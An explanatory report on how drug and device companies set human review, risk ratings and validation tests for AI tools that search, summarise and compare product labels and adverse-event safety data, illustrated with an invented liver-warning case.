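# Human review of AI tools used on drug and device labels and safety data

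## Labels, safety data and the AI tools used on them

Companies that sell medicines and medical devices have to keep each product's label consistent with the reports of harm they receive once patients use the product. The label is the approved information on how to use the product and what harm it can do. Staff in safety, labelling and regulatory teams constantly consult both, and many now do so with AI tools that search documents, summarise them or compare versions. Human review is the checking these people do before the company relies on a tool's output.

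Statistical methods for finding drug risks go back decades, according to CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report by regulators, companies and academics under the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences. (Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of the adverse effects of medicines.) Newer tools write fluent text, and their errors can be convincing enough to deceive the person checking it. A company's safety system must meet the existing rules whether or not it uses AI.

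### What counts as a label

Regulators use the word "label" for much more than the sticker on the box. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts several documents as the labelling of a prescription drug. The main one is the prescribing information, which doctors and pharmacists use for indications, dosage, contraindications, warnings, adverse reactions and interactions. The labelling also includes the text on the carton and container, and documents for patients such as a Medication Guide or Instructions for Use. In the EU, the summary of product characteristics serves the same purpose as the prescribing information, and patients get a package leaflet. A device's label is the text on the device and its packaging, together with the instructions for use.

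A company that sells one drug in sixty countries has dozens of local labels, each approved by a regulator. To keep them consistent, the company maintains a core data sheet, its own reference document for what every country's label should include about the drug's safety and use. No regulator approves the core data sheet. When the company learns of a new risk, it normally changes the core data sheet first and then asks each regulator to accept matching text.

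Local labels still differ from the core data sheet, often for good reasons. One regulator may have insisted on stronger wording, while another may never have approved a particular use. A warning that one regulator demands can also lead the company to change the core data sheet for all markets. A mismatch between the two documents is only sometimes a mistake, and it takes someone who knows the history to judge whether it is.

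### A liver warning, from the first report to the last label

In this example, an invented company sells an invented tablet for joint pain in the United States, the EU and 58 other countries. The tablet's core data sheet and every local label list "raised liver enzymes" as an adverse reaction and mention nothing worse. The deadlines below are real.

On 2 March a hospital pharmacist in Ohio phones the company to report that a woman of 54 who had taken the tablet for six weeks is in hospital with hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. The safety team takes the case through the usual steps of collection, triage, data entry, quality review, medical assessment and transmission to regulators. During this process, someone codes the event in MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for adverse events. A safety physician then decides whether the event is expected and whether it is serious. This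 event is serious because the patient is in hospital.

That last judgement determines the deadline. Under the US rule (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*), an event is unexpected if the current US label does not list it, or lists it only in a less severe or less specific form. In an example from the rule that is close to this case, hepatic necrosis is unexpected if the label refers only to elevated liver enzymes or hepatitis. The company has 15 calendar days from first receipt, so FDA must have the report by 17 March.

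If a person or tool had matched "hepatic necrosis" to "raised liver enzymes" because both concern the liver, the case would have gone into the next periodic report. These reports are quarterly for the first three years after approval, due 30 days after the quarter closes, and then annual, due within 60 days of the anniversary. One wrong match could delay reporting of the case by about four months for a new drug and up to fourteen months for an older one.

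The EU's medicines directive, 2001/83/EC, requires every serious suspected reaction to be reported within 15 days, whether or not the label lists it. Device makers have different deadlines, set in the US by 21 CFR Part 803 and in the EU by the Medical Device Regulation.

| What the company learns of | US deadline | EU deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drug: serious event, not on the label | 15 calendar days | 15 days |
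| Drug: serious event, already on the label | Periodic report (US cases) | 15 days |
| Drug: non-serious event | Periodic report (US cases) | 90 days (EU cases) |
| Device: death | 30 calendar days | 10 days |
| Device: serious injury | 30 calendar days | 15 days; 10 if unanticipated |
| Device: urgent threat to public health | 5 working days, where remedial action is necessary | 2 days |

The reporting duty falls on the company that holds the approval, called the applicant in US drug law and the marketing authorisation holder in the EU. A distributor named on a US label has the same 15-day duty, but may instead pass serious reports to the applicant within five calendar days. Companies often pay contractors to process cases, but the approval holder answers to the regulator even if a contractor or software vendor made the mistake.

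By June the company has nine similar reports. Together they form a safety signal, information suggesting a new or changed risk that needs investigation. The company's safety physicians check each case for other explanations (alcohol, viral hepatitis, other medicines) and for whether the liver recovered once the patient stopped the tablet. They also compare the number of reports with the number of people taking the drug. In a rule on label changes, FDA (2008) pointed to "reasonable evidence" of a causal association, rather than proof, as the standard for a new entry under Warnings and Precautions. If the evidence suggests an urgent problem, EU guidance gives the company three working days to notify the regulators.

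The company's safety committee accepts the signal, and the labelling team drafts new text for the core data sheet: a warning about severe liver injury, advice on blood tests, and hepatic necrosis in the list of adverse reactions. Safety, medical, legal and regulatory staff approve the wording. The quality team checks that people followed the written procedure and that the file contains the evidence for each change. Approval starts the timetable for local submissions, which the company usually sets itself.

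In the US, the regulatory team files a supplement to the drug's approval. A company may add or strengthen a warning based on newly acquired information and start using the new label as soon as FDA receives the supplement, under the rule in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application). This quick route excludes Highlights, the short summary at the top of the prescribing information, and most changes to a Medication Guide. If the liver warning belongs in those places too, those changes must wait for FDA's approval. The company must also promptly update its advertising to match the new label. Some devices have an equivalent quick route, as FDA (2008) noted in the same rule.

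FDA can also start a label change itself. Until 2007 it had little leverage over a reluctant company. Negotiations dragged on, and the agency's only other options were to move to withdraw the drug or warn the public, according to *FDA* (2013), an article on the blog Policy & Medicine. Section 505(o)(4) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added that year, gives the company 30 days from FDA's notice to propose new text or explain why it sees no need. Discussions then normally last no more than 30 days. FDA has 15 days after that to order the change, and the company has 15 more to comply.

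In the EU, the company applies for a variation to its authorisation. The standard assessment of a significant safety change takes 60 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions, and regulators can shorten it. In an emergency, the company can tell the regulator that it is restricting use immediately. If the regulator doesn't object within 24 hours, the restriction stands, and the company must submit the formal application within 15 days. The other 58 countries have their own timelines.

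For many months, the core data sheet and the labels differ. The core data sheet lists hepatic necrosis, the US label may already include it before FDA has approved the wording, the EU text is under assessment, and most other labels are unchanged. Anyone who checks the next liver case against the core data sheet may therefore call the event expected, but if the US label has not changed, the 15-day deadline still applies.

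### Where AI enters

Teams use AI on this chain mainly for search, summary and comparison. A safety scientist might use a tool to search every label, including those of similar drugs, for wording on liver failure. When the signal goes to committee, a tool might summarize the nine case narratives on one page. Later, labelling staff might use one to compare 60 local labels with the new core data sheet and list those that lack the warning.

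Each use is limited by the documents it relies on. FDALabel, FDA's free search tool, covers over 155,000 labelling documents, but FDA cautions that these are the versions companies have submitted. They can differ from the latest approved text because they may contain a strengthened warning that the agency is still reviewing. FDA does not require labels to use MedDRA terms, so a search by MedDRA term can miss an adverse event or pick up a disease the drug treats. FDA's *Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes (SrLC) Database Overview* describes a second database, which lists safety changes since January 2016 but leaves out generics, nonprescription drugs and vaccines.

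Most of the newer tools contain a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct one more likely. In use, the model generates a reply to a prompt one piece at a time. The choice among likely pieces is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This process does not involve looking up records, so an LLM can generate a sentence about liver monitoring that reads exactly like label text but appears in no label. This is usually called hallucination, which CIOMS defines as generated content that comes across as authoritative but is incorrect or misleading.

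Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the model answers. Engineers split the company's documents into passages and usually store each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the system converts it to numbers in the same way, places the closest passages in the prompt and instructs the LLM to answer from them, ideally with a reference to each one. CIOMS names RAG among the guardrails against hallucination. RAG helps, but the search may fetch last year's US label or miss the passage that contains the answer, and the model may still add a detail that none of the passages contains.

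### The two errors, and how to count them

The one-page summary of the nine liver cases might make a statement the source does not support, such as that all nine patients recovered, when one report gives no outcome. It might also omit the fact that two of the patients took no other medicine, which may be the strongest evidence against the tablet in the file.

Claims in an AI summary and omissions from it need different checks. A reviewer can check a claim such as "all nine recovered" by opening the nine reports, which is quick if the summary links each claim to its source passage. Links don't reveal omissions, because they attach only to text in the summary. To find an omission, the reviewer has to go to the source with some idea of what should be there, which is a good part of the work the tool was meant to save.

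Where the task is to find items in a set, two measures correspond roughly to these errors. Recall is the share of the true items that a tool finds, and it falls with every omission. Precision is the share of the items a tool reports that are correct, and it falls with every false report. Suppose that a year after the core data sheet changed, 20 of the company's 60 local labels still lack the liver warning. A tool flags 25 labels, and 18 of those really do lack it. Recall is 18/20, or 0.90, and precision is 18/25, or 0.72. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

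F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.72 × 0.90) / (0.72 + 0.90) = 0.80

A rival tool flags 20 labels and gets 16 right. Its recall and precision are both 0.80, so its F1 score is also 0.80, the same as the first tool's. But it misses four labels where the first tool missed two, and each missed label leaves doctors in one country without a warning. The first tool raises seven false alarms to the rival's four, which take a labelling specialist some time to check. F1 gives the two kinds of error equal weight, as CIOMS points out, but in this work they are seldom equally bad. Errors in a written summary are harder to count, because someone must first decide which facts the summary should contain.

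### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about oversight of these tools distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop. In the summary of its report, CIOMS describes the first as an arrangement where the decision results from an interaction between human and machine. With a human on the loop, the machine makes the decision, or returns a result, and a person checks it. For example, a safety physician is in the loop when she looks at a tool's proposed match between "hepatic necrosis" and the US label and then decides whether the event is expected. Her colleague is on the loop if he checks a weekly sample of incoming reports that the tool has sorted into serious and non-serious by itself.

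The boundary between in the loop and on the loop depends on the definition used. The same report's glossary takes its definitions from the European Commission's ethics guidelines, where "in the loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, and "on the loop" means that people can intervene in the design and monitor the operation. A specialist who checks all 25 flagged labels after the tool has finished is on the loop by the earlier definition and arguably in the loop by the glossary's. CIOMS acknowledges that the terms vary between sources and treats the division of work as a continuum. It also uses the term "human in command" for the people who decide whether to use a tool at all.

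A procedure that requires only "a human in the loop" leaves most of the review process undefined. The company still has to write down who reviews which outputs, whether the reviewer also sees the source, and whether an output can reach a regulator or a label before the reviewer has made a decision about it.

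## Deciding which uses to allow and how much review each needs

A company has to decide what an AI tool may do before it can write down who reviews which outputs. Neither FDA nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has published a list of permitted uses for label and safety work, or a required amount of review. Companies instead work from six texts. Only one, the EU's AI Act, is law, and it probably doesn't apply to most of these tools.

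### What regulators have written so far

The most detailed US text is FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These decisions include both the agency's rulings and the steps a company takes to comply with FDA's rules. Its examples include finding, evaluating and processing adverse event reports.

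The draft does not cover AI that only makes operations more efficient, such as tools for internal workflows or for writing regulatory submissions. This exclusion applies only if the use has no effect on patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A tool that formats the cover letter for the liver-warning supplement is clearly outside the draft. If the tool writes the warning itself, a missing sentence about blood tests could harm a patient, so the company would struggle to claim the exclusion. FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

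For uses within scope, FDA recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output and what other evidence they will have.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output deserves trust for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
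7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

FDA took the main ideas in its draft guidance from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, but the draft covers drugs, and FDA refers device makers to its device guidance. Companies normally keep their safety procedures on file for inspectors instead of submitting them to FDA, so the agency accepts that a safety team may complete all seven steps without consulting it first. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion article for the drug industry, still described the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

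EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) calls for close human supervision wherever companies use AI to draft, compile, edit, translate, tailor or review product information. This is the EU term for the summary of product characteristics, the package leaflet and related texts. EMA warns that language models produce plausible text that may be wrong or incomplete, and expects a quality review to ensure that all generated text is factually and syntactically correct before it goes to a regulator.

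EMA is more flexible about safety monitoring. It allows models that keep learning from new data to classify reports, score their severity and detect signals, provided the company validates and monitors the models and documents their performance. It also expects a plan that lists the likely failures and explains how to suspend the model, especially where no person is in the loop.

In January 2026 the two agencies issued ten common principles, which FDA (2026) presented as a foundation for developing good practice. The headings in FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* include "human-centric by design", "risk-based approach" and "clear context of use". None of the ten specifies how much checking an output needs. The CIOMS report of December 2025 gives much more detail on how people and machines can divide the work, but it is not legally binding. EMA staff told industry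 in February 2026 that the report was an important foundation for future guidance, according to the meeting notes in EMA (2026).

EMA is preparing its own guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance, as a set of questions and answers. It plans a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027, according to the *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting of its data steering group. In early results from a survey of regulators and companies, respondents considered human oversight the most critical topic for the guidance to address. A safety team that writes its procedure now will have to revisit it when the guidance comes out.

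The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), a software vendor's analysis, explains that whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended use, and that an organisation's duties depend on its role. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, for which duties apply from 2 December 2027. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, including medical devices, for which duties apply from 2 August 2028.

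Neither list includes drug labelling or the handling of adverse event reports, so an internal tool that searches labels or sorts reports is probably not high-risk. An AI function inside a device the company sells may well be high-risk. The company's lawyers should still check each tool. For high-risk systems, the Act requires that people can override or stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors they would otherwise catch. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and EMA's steering group has asked Commission staff to report on what the changes mean for medicines regulation.

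### Label wording and printed labels

A regulator approves the wording of a label because it makes claims about benefit and harm that need evidence. Printing is a manufacturing step that comes after the text is settled, and the danger then is that an operator puts last year's leaflet in the box or another product's label on the bottle. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines, therefore requires factories to examine printed labels, control who issues them and account for the number used.

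Suppose the EU accepts the liver warning in November. The labelling team has finished with the text, but the packaging site may still have 40,000 old leaflets, which it must keep out of any box packed after the changeover date. An LLM that compares the German leaflet text with the core data sheet falls under EMA's passage on product information, while a camera system that inspects leaflets on the packaging line falls under GMP. Software that compares the printer's proof with the approved text falls under both. Because the proof becomes the master copy for printing, the cautious choice is to treat this software as GMP.

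*Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide, applies to AI in manufacturing systems that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, which it classes as critical applications. EMA's inspectors wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of national inspectorates. Under the draft, critical applications may use only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input, so companies should not use LLMs in them. In non-critical work, a company may use an LLM if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable.

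Under the draft, if a company tests a model less thoroughly because its output feeds into a person's decision, the company must describe that person's responsibility, monitor their performance as it would in any manual process and keep records. For critical processes, this may mean checking every output.

In February 2026, after about 1,300 comments on the draft, EMA expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of the year. By June it expected to publish it in early 2027. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari. Existing GMP rules still apply to factories in the meantime, and the law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) that these rules are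 flexible enough to cover AI.

| Text | Legal force | Status in late 2026 | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Recommendations only, even once final | Draft | Oversight in proportion to model risk |
| EMA reflection paper | None; EMA's current thinking | Final since September 2024 | Close supervision of AI work on product information |
| Ten EMA–FDA principles | None | Published January 2026 | Human-centric design, no set amount of checking |
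| CIOMS report | None | Published December 2025 | Varies with how people and machine share the task |
| PIC/S draft Annex 22 | Part of the EU GMP guide once final | Draft, expected early 2027 | More review where there is less testing |
| EU AI Act | Law | In force; high-risk duties start December 2027 | Power to override or stop high-risk systems |

### Rating a use

FDA's draft provides the core of a rating method. It bases model risk on two ratings, and the risk rises with either one. Influence is the weight of the model's output among all the evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. FDA wants companies to rate consequence as if the model didn't exist, taking into account the severity and probability of the harm.

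FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In a clinical trial, a model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In a factory, an AI camera system checks the fill level of vials. The consequence of an error is high because the wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but staff also measure the volume in a sample from every batch, so the system's influence is low and the risk is medium.

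The sampling lowers the model's influence because it doesn't depend on the camera. Human review can lower a tool's influence in the same way. A physician who reads the nine liver reports and then the AI summary has her own evidence, but if she signs off after reading only the summary, she adds no evidence and the tool's influence stays high, however senior she is.

FDA notes in a footnote that some risk tools also count detectability, the chance of noticing the harm. This deserves its own rating in label and safety work, because a label passes through so many hands that everyone can assume someone further along will spot a mistake. A company could then rate each proposed use in this order:

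1. Write down the context of use: the question, the documents, who reads the output, what they do next and what else they have in front of them.
2. Rate the harm if the decision is wrong. It is high if a patient could come to serious harm or the company could miss a legal reporting deadline, and low if the error would only waste time.
3. Rate the tool's influence. It is low if the person who decides examines the sources herself, medium if she sees only the passages the tool chose, and high if she sees only the output or if nobody decides.
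4. Name the later step that would catch an error. It counts only if the person there works from the source and gets to it before the harm or the deadline. Do this once for false statements and once for omissions.
5. Combine harm and influence, and raise the result by one level if step 4 found nothing dependable.

FDA's two cases set part of the scale. Two high ratings give a high overall rating, and one high and one low give a medium. The company should fill in the rest before it rates a real use, or people will adjust the scale to suit the tool they want. It should also count each check only once. If the physician's own reading of the reports has already lowered the influence rating, the company can't count that reading again as the later step.

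Some quality teams multiply scores instead, which can hide serious risks. Suppose a team scores each use from 1 to 5 on harm, influence and the chance that an error goes unnoticed. A use that could kill someone might score 5 × 2 × 1 = 10, and one that could delay work by an afternoon might score 1 × 5 × 2 = 10, so both would get the same review.

At the low level, the user can check the passages she relies on, and a colleague can occasionally look through a batch of past outputs. At the medium level, a named reviewer should check every output that someone will act on against its source. At the high level, a qualified reviewer should check all outputs against their sources and search the sources for anything the tool left out before anyone acts. If the company doesn't have the staff for that, it should refuse the use or change it so that the tool has less influence.

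Privacy concerns may rule out a use before any of this is considered. The nine liver reports contain health data about real patients, so sending them to an outside vendor's model needs its own decision. For any AI that processes personal data, EMA recommends a separate risk assessment that also considers whether anonymised data would be enough.

### Four uses of the same tool

These ratings apply the method to the liver case.

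| Use | Harm | Influence | Would a later step catch the error in time? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading competitors' labels for background | Low | Medium | Usually | Low |
| Summarising the cases for a meeting that decides on the signal | High | High | Unlikely | High |
| Comparing 60 local labels: those the tool flags | High | Low | Yes | Medium |
| Comparing 60 local labels: those it doesn't flag | High | High | No | High |
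| Sorting adverse event reports without a person | High | High | Not before the deadline | High |

Using an AI tool to search competitors' labels is low-risk if the results are only background reading. A safety scientist who asks which other joint-pain drugs carry a liver warning will open the labels that interest her. The risk is higher if the answer goes into the signal assessment as "no similar drug has this warning". The tool's failure to find a label then counts as evidence against the signal, so somebody has to search for labels it missed.

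An internal AI summary is usually harmless in a weekly update that isn't used to make decisions. The safety committee's meetings are also internal, but the committee decides whether doctors in 60 countries get a warning. If its members see only a one-page summary of nine reports, they can't notice that it left out the two patients who took no other medicine. Either someone who has read all nine reports must check the summary before the meeting, or the members must read the reports themselves.

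The comparison needs two ratings, one for labels the tool wrongly flags and one for labels it wrongly passes, because people are likely to catch only the first kind of error. A specialist reads each flagged label before she files anything with the regulator, but no one has a reason to open a label the tool passed. In the earlier example, two of the 35 labels the tool passed lacked the warning.

A tool that sorts adverse event reports into serious and non-serious by itself has almost complete influence over the reporting deadline. If it classifies the hepatic necrosis case as non-serious, nobody is likely to catch the mistake within the 15 days. The same software, with the same accuracy, carries less risk if it only ranks the reports by apparent urgency and a person reads all of them within two days. The potential harm is still high, but the tool's influence is low, so the risk is medium.

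### Does every output need review?

Under this method, some outputs get only an occasional check. Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, has called for stricter review in manufacturing. He said that an expert from the factory's quality unit must review, clear and authorise any AI agent's output before anyone acts on it, and that FDA will treat over-reliance on AI as a violation. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reported the remarks. Davis's remarks followed an April warning letter to Purolea, a manufacturer that had relied on AI to write its specifications.

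The lawyers ask how much review this requires. They argue that companies would have a reason to build better tools if the amount could shrink as they showed a tool to be reliable. Without a clear answer, quality staff who could be held responsible for an error will not want to review less. FDA's draft guidance points towards a flexible requirement, since it makes oversight proportionate to model risk.

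Neither position directly binds a labelling or safety team, because Davis was speaking about manufacturing law, which gives the quality unit specific duties, and the guidance is a draft. But people inside drug companies are having the same argument, and industry associations have asked EMA for proportionate rules on pharmacovigilance and clinical development, according to its notes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026).

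How much review a use needs depends largely on whether anyone can tell in advance which outputs are likely to be wrong. For a model that sorts items into categories, engineers can often measure the model's confidence and send low-confidence cases to a person. Annex 22 suggests this, with an "undecided" result for cases where confidence is very low. Drapeau objects that this method fails for LLMs. The probability an LLM gives to its next word is not the probability that the statement is true, so a false sentence can score as highly as a correct one. A company that reviews only some of an LLM's outputs should therefore choose them by the harm an error would do, not by the model's confidence.

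Random samples have a different weakness: they are poor at finding rare errors. Take the 35 labels the tool passed, two of which lack the warning. If a specialist reads 10 of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one of the two is

1 − (25/35 × 24/34) ≈ 0.50

To raise that chance to 90%, she would have to read 24 of the 35, and she might still find only one of the two. For a serious new warning, she may as well read them all. A sample is more useful for estimating how often a tool makes errors over thousands of outputs.

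Reviewing every output one at a time can also miss errors. Bhandari describes a client that built a tool to rate the risk of manufacturing deviations. Its quality team approved every rating individually, and each looked reasonable. When he and the client later compared several months of ratings by site, they saw that one packaging site had never received anything above medium, though some of its deviations should have been rated high. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile" that the packaging site had no reason to use.

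A reviewer who saw one rating at a time was unlikely to spot this. A label tool could fail in the same way, for instance by missing warnings in every label translated from Japanese while each result looked plausible. So even with full review, someone needs to look at the results together every few months, by country, product and type of document.

For label and safety work, the stricter rule makes sense for any output that changes a label, goes to a regulator or decides which deadline applies to a case. Errors in these uses have serious consequences, and the source is usually short enough to read. Applying the rule to every background search as well would take up the same specialists' time and teach them to approve outputs without checking, which is how automation bias sets in.

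### The case for LLMs in critical manufacturing

At a February 2026 meeting, industry associations asked EMA to reconsider Annex 22's ban on LLMs and allow them in critical manufacturing uses under a risk-based framework. The regulators at the meeting took no position.

Drapeau writes that manufacturers already control many things that vary. A potency test on living cells gives slightly different results each time, and the people who run it vary even more. Companies deal with this by setting limits, training and qualifying staff, monitoring results and making a named person accountable. He would treat an LLM and its reviewer the same way and test them together. The qualification would cover one person using one version of one system for one task, and a change to any of these would mean reassessing it. He finds support in the draft annex, which already calls for more control over the reviewer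 where there is less assurance about the model.

He also admits that several of the draft's controls don't work for LLMs. A company can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. An LLM's explanation of an answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. The vendor may also change the model without the company's knowledge.

These admissions weaken Drapeau's comparison of LLMs with people. An operator who is unsure can stop and ask a colleague, while an LLM often continues in the same confident tone. The admissions also show that the drafters chose a weak reason for the ban. They object that an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, but engineers can switch off most of that randomness. The model may then repeat the same wrong answer, and the problems Drapeau lists would remain.

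EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect evidence on safeguards. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* says the agency is reassessing the ban, but EMA says only that it is still considering what the consultation results imply. If the ban stays, a labelling team could still use an LLM to draft the liver warning under close supervision, but the packaging site could not use the same model to decide whether the printed leaflet matches the approved text.

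## Testing a tool before use and after every change

The risk rating also determines how much evidence a company needs before it relies on a tool. In its draft guidance on AI, FDA recommends stricter acceptance criteria as the model risk rises. The labelling team's comparison tool is rated high-risk for the labels it doesn't flag, so the team needs to know how often the tool passes a label that is missing a warning. The team can't learn this from a vendor's demonstration, because the vendor picked the documents.

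### Building the test set

The team starts with the context of use from the risk rating and adds enough detail to test the tool. "Compares labels with the core data sheet" is too vague. A testable description would be that the tool reads the current core data sheet and one local label, which may be a scan and may be in any of 24 languages, and lists each required safety statement that the label omits or words more weakly. The team should also list the requests the tool should refuse, such as a comparison with an outdated core data sheet. Under the PIC/S draft of Annex 22, the description covers both common and rare variations in the input, and an expert in the process takes responsibility for it before acceptance testing starts.

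The test documents should be real labels in the state in which staff receive them, because each format causes its own errors:

- Tables: software that converts a PDF to plain text may read straight across two columns and attach a frequency to the wrong reaction.
- Footnotes: a footnote may limit a warning to the 100 mg tablet, and the conversion may move it to another page or drop it.
- Scanned PDFs: character recognition can turn "0.5 mg" into "5 mg" or lose a faint line.
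- Translations: a tool that translates a Japanese label into English before comparing it can weaken a warning on the way.

For this tool, a true item is a required safety statement missing from a label. Most current labels are complete, so they contain few true items. The team can collect hundreds from old labels across the company's products by pairing each core data sheet that introduced a warning with the last label version before the company added that warning.

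The team testing a tool shouldn't collect test cases by keyword. CIOMS warns that shortcuts for finding target events tend to leave out the difficult ones, which makes recall look better than it is. A search for "hepat" would miss labels that say only "liver failure", and the tool may well have trouble with the same labels.

Old versions also give the test set a far higher share of labels with gaps than the team will see in routine work, which inflates precision. The tool in the earlier example found 90% of the labels that lacked the warning and wrongly flagged 7 of the 40 that had it (17.5%). If half the labels in a test set lacked the warning, the tool's precision would be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.0875) = 0.84. In a routine check where only 3 of 60 labels lack it, the tool would find 2.7 of them on average and raise about 10 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 0.21. The team can therefore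 use old versions to measure recall and a random sample of current labels to measure precision.

The people who configure the tool must not see the test documents. The PIC/S draft calls for access controls on test data, no copies elsewhere, and a record of when and how often anyone used it. CIOMS warns about overlap in subject matter. If engineers adjusted the tool on joint-pain drugs and the team tests it on other joint-pain drugs, a good result is little evidence that the tool works on vaccines. An LLM may also have been trained on published labels, so the test set should include some that regulators approved after the model's training ended.

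### Agreeing on the right answers

Two labelling specialists mark every label independently, without seeing the tool's output. They need written rules for borderline cases, such as whether "liver problems" in a patient leaflet counts as the warning about severe liver injury. CIOMS notes that writing such rules can reveal that staff have been deciding the same cases differently for years. The team can't simply reuse old comparison records as the answer key, because the people who made them may have been inconsistent or followed rules that no longer apply.

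When the two specialists differ, they discuss the label, and if they still disagree, a senior colleague decides. The file should include both original answers and the reason for the decision. If they differed on one item in 20, a claim that the tool misses fewer than one in 100 depends heavily on how the colleague settled those cases.

When a question has more than one right answer, the answer key should list them all. For example, more than one MedDRA term could reasonably fit a reporter's phrase such as "her liver packed up". For a written summary, the specialists list the facts it must contain. Scores based on how many words a summary shares with a reference text are a poor substitute for this list, because "the patient recovered" and "the patient never recovered" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. A second LLM can grade summaries in bulk, but CIOMS says it should ideally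 be a different model from the one under test, and people usually have to check its grading against their own.

### Setting the limits and running the test

The team sets its acceptance limits before anyone runs the tool, because once people have seen a recall of 96%, they will find reasons why 96% is enough. Limits for the comparison tool might be a miss rate under 1%, no more than ten false alarms per 60 labels, and a clear error message for every file it can't read. Under the PIC/S draft, the limits must be at least as good as the performance of the process the tool replaces. A company that has never measured its specialists' performance would have to do that first, by giving them some of the same labels under their usual time pressure.

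The test uses the same model version, prompt, settings and document conversion as daily work. The team keeps every output and must explain any departure from the plan, including any test document it left out. If the tool can't open a scanned label and doesn't report this, each gap in that label counts as a miss.

After the planned test, experienced staff should try to make the tool fail. They might give it labels for two strengths of the same tablet in one file, or a label with its liver warning in the wrong section. This is error guessing, one of the methods in FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), a guidance for device makers.

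Someone then opens the source document for every miss and finds the cause. If the conversion lost a footnote, a better prompt won't help. Some misses should also worry the team more than others. CIOMS compares two errors by a tool that removes names from reports. If it leaves in a full name after "Mr", users may stop trusting it even if its recall is high. If it leaves in "AF", even an expert may be unable to tell whether that means a person's initials or atrial fibrillation. For the label tool, passing a label that doesn't mention the liver at all is an error like leaving in the full name.

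Some misses will turn out to be mistakes in the answer key. The specialists can correct these, but they should also recheck a sample of the items where the tool and the key agreed. Otherwise the corrections can only raise the score. Once engineers have used a miss to improve the tool, the document it came from is development data, and the next acceptance test needs new documents.

### How many true items a test needs

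A tool that finds every gap in the test may still miss some in live use. Suppose its real miss rate is p, and that it has the same independent chance of missing each true item. The chance that it misses none of n true items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants the highest miss rate that could still plausibly produce a clean result. By convention, "plausibly" means with a chance of at least 5%, so the limit is where

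(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a tool misses none of the n true items in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To claim a miss rate under 1%, the team needs about 300 true items and no misses. Only documents with a gap count towards n. If 40 of 1,000 test labels lack a warning, the test has 40 true items, and even a perfect result leaves a possible miss rate of about 7%.

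One miss makes the bound much worse. The team now has to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If the tool misses one of n true items, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 4.7/n. With 300 true items, that one miss raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, although the tool missed only 0.3% of them.

| Misses in the test | Upper bound with 300 true items | True items needed to claim under 1% |
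|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The tool that missed 2 of 20 labels had a recall of 0.90, but with so few true items its real miss rate could be as high as 28%.

The team has to choose a row of the table before the test. If it starts with 299 items and adds more each time the tool misses one, a bad tool gets several chances to pass. Good tools also often fail the smallest test. A tool with a real miss rate of 0.3% has only a 41% chance of missing none of 299 items, but a 71% chance of missing two or fewer of 628. A company that can find the extra documents should usually choose the larger test.

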